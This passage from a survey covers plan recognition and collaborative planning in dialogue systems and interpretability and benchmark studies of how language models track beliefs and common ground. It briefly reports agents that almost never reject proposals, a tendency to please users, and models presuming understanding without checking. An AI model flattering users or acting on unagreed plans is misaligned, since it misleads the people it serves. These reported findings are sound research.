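The upper formula means only that Ana believes the train has a platform. The lower one means that there is a particular platform she believes it leaves from, so she would be worth asking. The assistant can believe this without knowing which platform it is.

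### At the information desk

Most of the group's examples take place at the information desk of a railway station in Toronto. In one, a passenger says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" and the clerk answers "Gate 8". The passenger hasn't used a verb or mentioned a gate. According to Perrault and colleagues, the clerk could get from the question to the answer like this:

1. He takes the utterance as a request about a train to Windsor, with 3:15 as its time of either departure or arrival.
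2. He expects people at his desk to want either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one.
3. Arriving trains have Toronto as their destination, so a train *to* Windsor must be departing. He infers that the passenger wants to board it.
4. He looks for obstacles to this plan. The passenger knows when the train leaves, but probably not where.
5. He removes the obstacle by telling the passenger the gate.

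Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, set out rules for inferring a person's plan. A planner moves from a wanted effect to an action that would produce it, and from the action to its preconditions. An observer follows the same links in the opposite direction. If a clerk believes that a passenger wants something that is a precondition of an action, he can plausibly infer that the passenger wants to perform the action. If he believes that the passenger wants to perform an action, he can plausibly infer that the passenger wants its effects.

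These are guesses, since the same precondition can serve many actions. The program therefore searches from both the utterance and the expected goals, and tries to join the two partial plans. It rates a plan lower if the person couldn't carry it out, or if it would achieve something that is already the case. If the search leaves two goals open, the clerk can ask. For example, when a person says "When is the Windsor train?", the clerk can't tell whether they are travelling or meeting someone, so he asks "The train to Windsor?" before giving the time.

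The ratings also help explain *indirect speech acts*, in which a speaker performs one act by performing another. Someone who asks whether you can pass the salt would gain nothing from a literal answer if you obviously can, so the search continues until it reaches a request for the salt. But a similar question can be literal, as when a parent leaving a child at the station asks "Do you know when the train leaves?" and wants only a yes or a no.

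If someone remarks that it is cold, you might close the window to be helpful, even if they weren't asking you to. On Perrault and Allen's account, the remark was a request only if the speaker intended you to work out that they wanted the window closed. The program represents this by applying its rules inside a nested belief, namely what the hearer thinks the speaker wants the hearer to infer.

Perrault and Allen tested the program by having it play the railway clerk, and it could handle all the examples in their paper. They chose the setting because the conversations are short and people who come to the desk have few goals. If a man asked about the Windsor train because he had left his umbrella on it, the program would probably just give him a gate number.

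### When the speaker's plan is wrong

The clerk can also reply that there won't be a train until tomorrow, because the Toronto model keeps the passenger's beliefs about trains separate from the clerk's. It doesn't do the same for beliefs about how actions work. Pollack points out in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors* that Allen's system has a single set of operators, which it attributes to both parties. One of its rules lets the system infer that a person who wants P also wants to perform an action that has P as a precondition. But the rule doesn't specify who believes that P is a precondition. If only the system believes it, the person may have a different plan in mind, and if the belief is meant to be the person's, the system needs a way to find out that the person holds it.

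Pollack treats a plan as a state of mind, drawing on a distinction made by Bratman. If I plan to find out how Kathy is by calling the hospital, not knowing that she has gone home, my plan will fail, but I still have it. Roughly, I have a plan to achieve a goal if I believe that I can perform certain acts and that they will achieve the goal, and I intend to perform them for that purpose. A system that attributes a plan to me therefore also attributes these beliefs, and can compare them with its own.

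In Pollack's main example, a user of a computer mail system wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. The content of a helpful reply depends partly on where the system disagrees with the user. The last column shows the same distinctions for Ana, who wants to be in Leeds by noon and asks which platform the 9:00 train leaves from.

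| The system's judgement | Reply to the mail user | Reply to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is valid. | The command to type | "Platform 4." |
| The act is impossible (*unexecutable*). | Nobody can set that permission, but a password-protected directory would keep Tom out. | "The 9:00 isn't running, but the 8:40 from Northgate would get you there." |
| The act is possible but won't achieve the goal (*ill-formed*). | The command, with a warning that Tom manages the system and permissions don't apply to him | "Platform 4, but it doesn't reach Leeds until 12:20." |

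Pollack calls a query *incoherent* when the system can't find a belief that would explain it. For example, if someone wants to talk to Kathy and therefore asks how to stand on their head, the natural reply is "Huh?" The mail user's mistake, however, can be explained by a false belief that file permissions bind everybody. To correct the user helpfully, the system has to represent that belief while rejecting it.

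Pollack built these ideas into SPIRIT, a small demonstration system that answers questions about computer mail. It covers only what Pollack calls simple plans, in which doing one thing amounts to doing another, as typing a command amounts to deleting a message. Taking a taxi to catch a train is outside its scope, because the taxi ride only makes it possible to board. The model also assumes that the system is right whenever it and the user disagree. This is reasonable for questions about a mail program, but less so for Ana's trip, since she may have heard about a replacement bus that the assistant has no record of.

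### Plans that belong to both partners

In Pollack's model, one person has a plan and another tries to understand it. Grosz and Sidner extended the model in 1990 to plans that two people make together, which they called *SharedPlans*. They wanted to explain coordination without positing a primitive joint intention like Searle's, and without requiring one partner to intend to perform the other's actions. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, list several faults in that version. It assumed that every joint action divides directly into actions by individuals, it didn't commit partners to each other's success, and it said too little about partners who have agreed to do something but don't yet know how.

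Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make dessert together. Kate has decided on mushroom puffs but hasn't chosen a recipe. To have a collaborative plan for the meal, the two need:

- mutual belief in a *recipe*, meaning a way of doing the whole thing, which may still be incomplete;
- an intention on each side that the meal get made;
- an intention on each side that the other succeed in their part;
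- plans for the parts, which may belong to one of them, as with the lasagne, or to both, as with the dessert.

If Kate and Dan have worked out how they will do everything, they have a full SharedPlan. Until then they have a partial one, though they may already start cooking. Dan needn't know how Kate makes her puffs, but both must know how they will make the dessert together. They also have to avoid conflicts between their separate plans, such as needing the same pan at the same time, and tell each other if they notice one.

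Grosz and Kraus say that their definitions have the features Bratman required of shared cooperative activity in a 1992 article: commitment to the joint activity, commitment to supporting one another, and mutual responsiveness. Partners show the first by intending that the meal get made, and the second by intending that the other succeed. When they look out for conflicts over the pan, they are being responsive and making their sub-plans mesh. Bratman's requirement that intentions interlock is not listed separately. Kate partly meets it by intending that Dan succeed at his part, because she can't then be planning to push him out of the kitchen.

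In the train case, Ana and the assistant have a recipe in which it buys a ticket and she catches the train. The cancellation doesn't affect the assistant's part, since it has already bought the ticket. But it also intends that she catch the train, which gives it a reason to tell her about the cancellation. Cohen and Levesque derive the same result from the goal of making a failure mutually believed. The SharedPlans explanation has the advantage of also giving the assistant a reason to mention smaller difficulties that wouldn't make the goal impossible, such as a long queue at the ticket barriers.

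### From SharedPlans to programs

Grosz and Kraus intended their logic as a specification for designers, not as a program to run. To use it in conversation, a program must connect each utterance to the plan, and Lochbaum gives a way to do this in *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure*. Each segment of a conversation has its own purpose, and the hearer determines whether an utterance opens a new segment, contributes to the current one or completes it. Blaylock, Allen and Ferguson describe the basic procedure in *Managing Communicative Intentions with Collaborative Problem Solving*. After an utterance, the hearer ascribes certain beliefs and intentions to the speaker, adopts them if willing, and adds the result to the SharedPlan. If Ana says "I'll need a taxi to Northgate", the assistant would connect this to the part of the plan that gets her to the station. If it agreed,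 the taxi would become part of what they both intend.

COLLAGEN, a system that helps people use software, applies a version of this algorithm to part of the theory. It uses the current state of the shared plan to generate a menu of things the user can say, which avoids most of the difficulty of understanding language. For example, the user can propose a task with "Let's do X", ask how to do a step, or ask "Where are we?" The menu prevents the program from misunderstanding the user's words, but it also limits the user to what the designers provided for.

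Blaylock and colleagues found SharedPlans too coarse for ordinary dialogue. The theory treats working out the details of a recipe as a single operation, but a group may take dozens of utterances to do it, and a dialogue system has to know what each utterance is for. They also objected that the theory describes how people collaborate on making a plan, but not on carrying it out. Ana and the assistant do both at once, since they may still be discussing the taxi after the assistant has bought the ticket.

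Their own model has a problem-solving state that neither partner can change alone. Ana can propose a new goal, but it enters the state only if the assistant cooperates. The partners can then defer the goal, which keeps the commitment but sets it aside. They can also abandon it without achieving it, or release it when they believe they have achieved it. If Ana defers a goal by saying "let's leave the hotel for now", the assistant should stop looking for rooms but bring up the hotel again before she travels. A separate *task model* holds the domain-specific knowledge, so designers can use the rest of the system for trips, medication or kitchen design.

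### Eva

*Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023), the most complete recent system in this tradition, is based on Cohen and Levesque's theory. It speaks through an animated avatar and stores its own beliefs, goals and intentions, and those it ascribes to the user, as logical formulas. A neural network translates what the user says into such a formula. Eva then infers the user's plan and adopts the user's goals unless they conflict with its own goals or obligations. It looks for obstacles, as the Toronto clerk did, and plans how to remove them. It plans each utterance, so it needs no script.

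In a sample dialogue with Eva, a user asks whether there are any covid vaccination centres nearby. Eva infers that the user wants to know which centres are nearby so they can go to one and get vaccinated. It names a pharmacy and gives directions. If it assigns the inferred goal a probability below 0.6, it also asks whether the user would like to be vaccinated.

Eva's further questions come from the preconditions of that plan. The pharmacy must have vaccine, and Eva believes the pharmacy knows whether it does, so Eva asks the pharmacy. The user must also be eligible, so Eva asks the user's age. When the user asks "why do you ask?", Eva looks up the goal that led it to plan the question and answers that it needs to determine whether the user is eligible. It still has the goal of learning the user's age, so it apologises and asks again. After hearing that the user is 45, Eva asks about their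 occupation, because people under 55 qualify only if they are essential workers.

Eva also has default beliefs about what users know. It assumes that someone who wants an appointment knows which day would suit them, so it asks. The user answers "Monday the earliest time available", which gives a condition instead of a time. Cohen and Galescu argue that such answers are hard to handle for the many commercial systems that treat conversation as filling in a form. Eva represents the condition, finds that 9 a.m. satisfies it, and offers to book that time.

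Cohen and Galescu report that the system runs in real time, and they provide annotated dialogues and a video. This evidence establishes that the parts work together, which many researchers had doubted was possible with a logic of intention. But the designers' own sample conversations can't show how often the system would misjudge a stranger's goal, or whether people would find its reasons useful.

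### A language model with a record of its partner

A designer can also use a language model to run the conversation and give it explicit records. Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller (2025) tested this in *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game* with a two-player game. Both players see the same six rooms and the corridors connecting them, but each sees only their own coins in the corridors. They have to agree on a round trip that visits every room once and collects the most coins for the pair. The best corridor for one player may be poor for the pair, so they have to exchange information. There are only 60 possible round trips, ignoring direction, so a program given all the coin values could check them all instantly.

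Jeknić and colleagues started with the language model GPT-4o alone. It failed to retain information from its partner, and sometimes proposed what suited the partner instead of what was best for both. They then built three more versions, each with more support than the last, and had each version play 100 games against a copy of itself.

| Version | Correct route (%) | Best route (%) |
|---|---|---|
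| Language model alone | 71 | 28 |
| With a record of the partner's coins | 65 | 25 |
| With a record of the rooms agreed on and remaining as well | 86 | 17 |
| With an exact route-finding program as well | 98 | 45 |

The full system was much better than the language model alone, but a record of the partner's knowledge didn't help by itself. The largest gain in correct routes came with the record of what the players had agreed, and the gain in best routes came with the route-finding program. That program needs the partner's numbers, so the record of the partner's knowledge became useful once the program could calculate with it. The program counted any of the partner's coins missing from that record as zero, which could make unexplored corridors look worse than they were.

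The results were more modest with human partners. In 50 games for each version, the full system found the best route in 20 per cent and the language model alone in 10 per cent, a difference of only five games. The full system reached a route in roughly the top tenth in 32 per cent of games, compared with 26 per cent for the language model alone. Fewer of its games ended in an agreed submission, 76 per cent against 88. In most of the unfinished games, with either version, players didn't press the submit button or hardly communicated. Jeknić and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to sampling, since they tested the full system on a weekday and the language model alone at a weekend.

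The system also couldn't go back on a partial agreement. If a human player suggested going a different way from a room they had already passed, it couldn't correct its record, although it could still revise a complete route. An assistant with this limitation would keep the 9:00 in its plan after the operator had cancelled it. When playing against each other, the agents almost never rejected a proposal outright, which Jeknić and colleagues connect with the tendency of such models to please the user.

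GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so its scores are a poor guide to how a current model would play alone. The comparison is better evidence of which kind of record helped with which part of the task.

### The price of an explicit reason

Every system that plans with operators needs someone to describe the actions in its domain. Cohen and Galescu call this a major requirement for building a system like Eva. For Ana's trip, the designer would have to specify that a passenger must be at the right station before departure, that a cancelled train can't carry anyone, and that a ticket may be valid on only one train. If the designer left out the ticket rule, the assistant could send her to the 8:40 train with a ticket for the 9:00 without detecting the problem.

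In return, people can inspect the plan. If the assistant sent Ana to the wrong station, its designer could check whether it had the wrong departure point, mistook "mm" for agreement, or lacked a rule. When Eva explains why it asked a question, the explanation comes from the same plan that produced the question. A language model can also give a reason when asked, but it generates that reason as further text, which may not describe what led to the question.

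A plan that can be inspected can still be based on a misreading. Eva's network might translate a sentence into the wrong formula, and Eva would then accurately explain why it was pursuing a goal the user never had. The game-playing system used a language model to extract the partner's numbers from messages, and it had trouble when a player accepted a suggestion and then mentioned the coins available "from there". Designers can reduce this risk by having the assistant state the goal or agreement it has recorded before acting on it.

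Nobody could write all the operators needed by an assistant that answers questions on any subject. But buying a train ticket involves few actions, and mistakes cost money, so explicit preconditions for the purchase seem worth writing even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation. The assistant could then check before paying that the train is running, and that Ana has agreed to it and knows which station it leaves from.

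## What language models track about who knows what

ViewGen and Eva store what the user believes separately from what the program believes. A language model has no separate store for the user's beliefs. It receives one long text, containing the conversation and any instructions, notices and search results that the system adds, and repeatedly predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word. If the assistant is a language model that has read the operator's notice, the notice is in the same text as Ana's messages, and nothing in the model's design marks it as something she hasn't seen.

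To make a prediction, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, its *activations*, and revises the list through dozens of layers. In each layer, components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Any agent model of Ana must be in these activations or in text that the model writes, such as a note that she still expects the 9:00 to run.

There is some reason to expect that training produces agent models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a reference and he has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions. To continue the story well, a model has to infer what each character believes and wants, as an author would. Language models therefore probably represent characters' beliefs in some form, but the example doesn't show how they do so or whether they also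 represent the beliefs of the person they are talking to.

### Reading activations and changing them

To test whether a language model represents what a character believes, researchers record the model's activations while it reads many stories, then train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the character's beliefs from those activations. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain information about the beliefs. But *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that information a probe can read may have no effect on what the model does.

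In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) altered the activations of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and raised its accuracy on questions about characters' beliefs from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent. Their probes then detected more activity associated with perceiving emotions, and they conclude that emotional understanding accounts for the improvement. The probes alone can't rule out that this activity was a side effect.

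Researchers get causal evidence by changing a model's activations and checking whether its answer changes as predicted. In *patching*, they replace some activations with those from a different story. In *steering*, they add a fixed pattern, such as the average difference between activations for false-belief and true-belief stories. They also need to try a random change of the same size as a comparison, because almost any large disturbance can alter an answer.

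Researchers had used steering on beliefs by 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in which steering along directions found by probes changed the models' performance, even on tasks the probes weren't trained for. It also reports that representations of what is true stayed fairly stable when the wording changed, but representations of what someone else believed did not.

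### Beer, coffee and tea

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model finds a character's belief, based mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee".

They then took activations from a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and patched them into the first story at the last token before the answer. Patching the late layers changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activations contained the drink itself. Patching the middle layers changed the answer to "beer", which is the right answer in neither story. This makes sense if the middle layers contain only a pointer to the drink mentioned first, which is tea in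 the second story but beer in the first.

Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*. The model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance and keeps the labels together. When asked a question, it uses the labels to look back for the right drink. Prakash and colleagues had predicted the odd answer "beer" from this hypothesis, so the result is much stronger evidence than a successful probe.

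Some of the stories also stated whether one character could see what the other did. If Bob couldn't see Carla, the correct answer to what he believed was in her cup was "unknown". Patching in activations from a story where he could see her changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. The model's record of who could see what therefore affects the beliefs it attributes to each character.

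The assistant needs the same kind of record about Ana and the notice. But these stories had only two characters and stated who could see whom, while nothing in Ana's conversation states that she can't see the operator's notices. The experiments also used only stories whose questions the model already answered correctly.

### The model's picture of its user

Language models also make inferences about the person they are talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions in the activations of several chatbots that correspond to these inferences. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for a compact representation of the user that they could both read and rewrite.

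Researchers compressed a model's activations at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers and inserted these into a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the copy answered multiple-choice questions about the user much as the original did. The questions covered 13 attributes, including education, gender and trust in AI. The aim was to recover what the model had inferred about the user, whether or not it was true.

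Rewriting the 128 numbers changed the targeted inference in Llama-3.1-8B 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for steering the full activations and 13 per cent for a random change. The intervention wasn't very precise, because it also changed 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes. When Holmov and colleagues changed the model's inference about the user's intent, its tendency to refuse the same harmful request also changed.

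This is causal evidence for the part of an agent model that covers the user's traits and general intent. The evidence doesn't cover what the user believes about a particular matter, such as whether the 9:00 will run. *CoSToM* (2026) describes a similar method for beliefs, desires and intentions in dialogue. One copy of a model reads the conversation, and a second copy answers questions from the first one's activations.

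### Minds or patterns?

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with stories in which someone puts an object away, leaves, and doesn't see another person move it. The child has to say where the first person will look for the object. Language models can often answer such questions correctly, but researchers disagree about why.

Models may simply have learned how false-belief stories usually go. In a well-known version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes that removed the false belief, for example by making the bag transparent, and models still answered as if the person had been misled. Ullman concluded that models probably don't have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply that many of these errors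 come from a poor grasp of the physical world, since many disappeared once the story spelled out that people can see through a transparent bag. A model that misses this may still keep track of beliefs but be wrong about what the person saw.

Patterns in language could also explain part of the success. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 short passages to 41 models, all much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Only 14 models were sensitive to whether the character had seen the object move. The best were right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Both people and models were more inclined to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the…" than after "John looks for the book in the…". This bias in people was within the range found in the models, so exposure to language might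 be enough to produce it. But people were more sensitive than any of the models to what the character had seen, which suggests that they rely on more than exposure to language.

A recent experiment supports a third explanation. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared stories about false beliefs with two kinds of problem that involve no minds. In one, the model had to say what a photograph showed after the scene had changed. The other used Python code, in which `b = a.copy()` gives *b* its own copy of a list, while `b = a` makes *b* another name for the same list. If the program then changes the original list, the copy becomes outdated, much as Ana's belief did when the operator cancelled her train.

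In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same attention heads responded to all three kinds of mismatch. Other heads, in later layers, then retrieved the old or the new value. To test whether the shared heads did the same job each time, Sahin and colleagues steered 22 of them while the model answered questions about beliefs. A pattern from photograph problems moved the answer slightly more than one from belief stories, and a pattern from code had 75 per cent of the belief pattern's effect. The same patterns had almost no effect when shuffled among the heads. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, as the belief pattern had only 36 per cent of the code pattern's effect on code problems.

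So the model was doing more than repeating a familiar story, but this mechanism isn't specific to minds. Human brains seem to differ, since one region responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out belief-specific mechanisms elsewhere in the model. They also point out that GPT-4o scored only 9 per cent in an earlier study that searched for especially difficult stories, so what works in simple stories may fail in complicated ones.

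The assistant doesn't need a mechanism used only for beliefs. Wilks and Bien's program worked out what Frank believed by copying and comparing ordinary records, and nobody would call it a flaw that the program could have handled photographs the same way. But the assistant does have to attach each outdated belief to the right person. The lookback experiments suggest that a model can do this for two characters, but the experiments with photographs and code didn't test whether the shared heads distinguish one person's belief from another's.

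### Answering, using and sharing

Tests often treat three abilities as one: reporting what a person believes, using that belief in a reply, and tracking which beliefs are shared. When asked, the assistant may correctly answer that Ana expects the 9:00 train to run, but fail to use this when she asks only for the platform. Even an assistant that uses it may not track which beliefs it shares with Ana, so it might write "your new train" before she has heard of one.

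Early tests mainly checked whether models could answer questions about who knew what. FANToM, which Kim and colleagues published in 2023, did this with conversations where some participants had missed part of the discussion. But *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models that correctly predict what someone believes don't always act accordingly.

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, directly tested GPT-4o-mini's choice of actions in 200 simulated scenes. In one, a character asks another to open a window whose handle is broken. If only the listener knows about the handle, the listener should mention it. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open the window. The model often chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. However, GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and some of the expected answers are debatable. For instance, when both characters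 know that the handle is broken, the listener is supposed to take "Can you open the window?" as a literal question.

Success at a joint task doesn't show that partners have built common ground. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which two players describe photographs to find out which ones they both have. Human pairs scored 16.6 out of 18 on average, using 338 words in 74 short turns. Pairs of GPT-4.1 players scored 15.0, but used 800 words in about 15 turns and were slower to settle on shared descriptions. GPT-4.1 also tended to copy its partner's guesses, which raised its score whenever the two players had the same correct answers.

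### Three people who each see one side

In the Distributed Partial Information Puzzle, three directors each see a different side of a Lego structure and have to tell a builder how to build it, so nobody can solve the puzzle alone. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) recorded groups of four people working on the puzzle and annotated what they said, how they gestured and which blocks they moved. They gave the annotations to three language-model systems, one of which used GPT-5-mini and switched to GPT-5 when the smaller model left out part of its output.

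They also wrote a program based on the simple rules that people believe what they see, what they say and what their actions imply. It counted a fact as common ground when at least two people accepted it at the same time. The table gives the average overlap with the correct set of facts at the end of nine sessions, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). In the last row, the "correct" set is the common ground the rules produced.

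| Task | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini / GPT-5 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the structure from the builder's moves | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 | Not tested |
| Predict the structure from speech, gestures and moves | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Predict the group's common ground | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.36 | Used as the standard |

The low scores in the last row are weak evidence that the models can't identify common ground, because the rules predicted the finished structure less well than two of the models did. The rules also detect only matching beliefs, which may not be mutual. In a tenth group, which failed to solve the puzzle, two of the three systems matched the rules perfectly, but only because the confused participants had almost no common ground to identify.

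### A clue for one player only

*Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) gives a better test of whether a model can use what it shares with a particular partner. It uses a storytelling game based on the board game *Dixit*. One player secretly chooses a picture and gives a clue, and the others try to pick out the picture. The clue-giver scores only if some but not all of the others guess correctly, so the clue mustn't be too obvious.

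In games among four models, most clues were too obvious. Everyone guessed correctly from 59 per cent of Gemini-2.5-Pro's clues and 75 per cent of GPT-5's. The researchers then gave two players the same set of stories and told them that they shared it. This reduced the proportion of obvious clues by 30 to 50 per cent for the strongest models. Gemini-2.5-Pro, for example, hinted at a picture of a turkey by mentioning a Thanksgiving dinner from one of the stories, a reference that only its partner could recognise.

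In another version, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 had the same stories, but in some games they weren't told this. They had a record of the last three rounds, so they might have inferred it from each other's clues.

| Player | Told that they share the stories? | Clues that referred to a story | Reasoning that showed awareness of sharing | Score for giving clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
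| Gemini-2.5-Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro did at least as well without being told, yet its written reasoning almost never mentioned that its partner might know the stories. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the stories influenced its clues only because they were in the text it had read. If so, it benefited from common ground without representing it as common, and would probably have given the same clues to a partner who had never read the stories. The awareness figures are not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may omit information in its activations. But GPT-5's drop in score suggests that it did depend on being told.

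### Agreements that hide a disagreement

A technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it", and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version of the Torch software, but the engineer spends the week on its successor, PyTorch. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a form of false common ground that doesn't show in the conversation, because neither person hesitates or objects.

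Researchers had a language model write dialogues between two characters with private goals and assumptions, and planted disagreements that the characters never discussed. Another model then read each dialogue and either listed the hidden disagreements or wrote multiple-choice questions to expose them. A simulator answered the questions separately for each character. A question counted as finding a disagreement if the two characters' answers differed and an automatic check confirmed that the difference was real and undiscussed.

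The researchers scored nine models on 300 test dialogues using F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the planted disagreements and wastes few questions. When the models listed disagreements, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored highest, at 33.8 per cent. All nine scored higher when they wrote questions, with GPT-5.4 rising from 32.2 to 49.5 per cent to take first place. After special training, the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 28.0 to 51.8 per cent.

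In 18 real meetings, the trained model found an average of 2.89 unspoken disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. This is better evidence than the scores on invented dialogues, because the participants themselves judged whether they had disagreed.

When Liu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 see the characters' private goals, assumptions and thoughts, its score rose to 84.4 per cent. They conclude that the difficulty lies in inferring each person's private perspective. But the conversation may often contain too little information for any model to infer it. An assistant that takes part in the conversation can ask. If Ana tells it to "sort out the return", she may want a ticket or just a list of trains, and asking her which is more reliable than rereading her messages.

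### Writing the partner model down

A designer can also have a language model keep an explicit record of its partner. Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, do this with probabilities. At the start of a conversation, their system lists three to five things the partner might intend and assigns each a probability. After each utterance, it estimates how likely the partner would have been to say that under each intention, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

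```
new probability of an intention ∝
    old probability × likelihood of the utterance given that intention
```

Suppose the assistant has told Ana about the cancellation and considers three possibilities. She then asks, "Is there anything the night before?"

| Ana's possible intention | Old probability | Likelihood of her question | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 8:40 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
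| Travel the night before | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Call off the trip | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The system also calculates a confidence score, which is 0 when all the intentions are equally likely and 1 when one intention has all the probability. Here the score rises from 0.06 to 0.39. The system asks questions when the score is low and acts on the most likely intention when it is high. It adds the probabilities to the model's text before each reply, so a designer can inspect them.

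In 90 simulated social situations, adding this record to Qwen2.5-7B raised its overall score from 3.13 to 3.45. Xia and colleagues report this as a gain of 9.0 per cent, although these figures give about 10. On the 14 hardest situations, they report a gain of 4.1 per cent. The overall score with the record was slightly higher than when the model was given its partner's true intention, but that score combines seven measures, including how much information the model gained and the quality of its relationship with its partner. On achieving its own goal, the model scored 7.62 with the true intention, 7.32 with the recorded probabilities and 6.71 with neither.

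The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the probabilities. At every turn, Qwen had help from GPT-4o, a considerably stronger model, which proposed the intentions and estimated the likelihoods. A fairer comparison would have given Qwen advice from GPT-4o without any probabilities. The record also covers only what the partner intends. Before Ana heard about the cancellation, such a system could have assigned a probability near 1 to her intending to take the 9:00 and still had no entry for whether she had seen the notice.

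## Whether language-model assistants act on what was agreed

A system that correctly infers what Ana intends can still act on a plan she has never agreed to. Early language models seldom checked for agreement. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations in which people taught English, gave emotional support or asked for donations. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite each message from the teacher, supporter or fundraiser, using only the conversation up to that point. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

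On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain one of these. In the emotional-support conversations, it asked follow-up questions in 11 per cent of its messages, compared with 28 per cent for people, and it never asked a clarifying question. It responded as if it had understood, which Shaikh and colleagues call presuming common ground.

Part of the cause seems to be the stage of training in which a model learns to produce answers that raters prefer. The longer a small open model was trained this way, the less its use of these acts resembled people's. In one set of training data, 18 per cent of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 14 per cent of the preferred ones. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more questions didn't help much, because it then asked follow-up questions in 42 per cent of its messages, far more than people do, and often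 in places where people didn't.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in logs of real use. Users asked about sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. Users corrected the models in 18 per cent of their messages and human assistants in only 3 per cent. The paper also reports that users clarified three times as often as the models, but this is weaker evidence, because the human assistants clarified no more often than the models did.

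They then tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on requests that needed a clarifying question, a follow-up question or neither. The models scored 23 per cent on average, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, because they almost always answered without asking anything. A small model scored 54 per cent when a second program predicted which requests would cause trouble and prompted it to ask a question.

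A clarifying question is of little use if the assistant ignores the answer. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the AI partner often failed to clarify even when asked to, and often kept its old assumptions after being corrected. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that people who have answered clarifying questions may feel better understood and therefore check the final answer less carefully.

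### Accepted or ignored

An assistant that works for Ana for months also has to remember which of its proposals she accepted. Suppose it proposes in March to book her on the next train whenever the operator cancels hers, and she replies only by asking it to send her slides to Leeds. If the operator cancels her train in June, the assistant should ask before booking, because she never accepted the proposal. If she had replied "Yes, always do that", it should book without asking.

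In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether an assistant can distinguish what it proposed from what it and the user established, and act accordingly. They call this ability *Grounding Awareness*. In one scenario, the assistant says it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user either makes this the default or asks an unrelated question about getting grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening.

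The researchers used language models to draft 160 such scenarios, reviewed them, and placed them in histories of 18 conversations spread over two to five months. Each scenario has five versions, which makes 800 test instances. In four versions, the assistant makes the proposal and the user accepts it, ignores it, accepts it with a limit, or accepts it and later changes it. In the fifth, the assistant never makes the proposal. The later request is the same in all five.

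The main score, *sensitivity*, compares the accepted and ignored versions. An assistant earns a point for a pair only if it acts when the user accepted the proposal and asks when the user ignored it. A fixed habit therefore earns nothing:

| Strategy | User accepted | User ignored | Average score per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Always ask | Wrong | Right | 0 |
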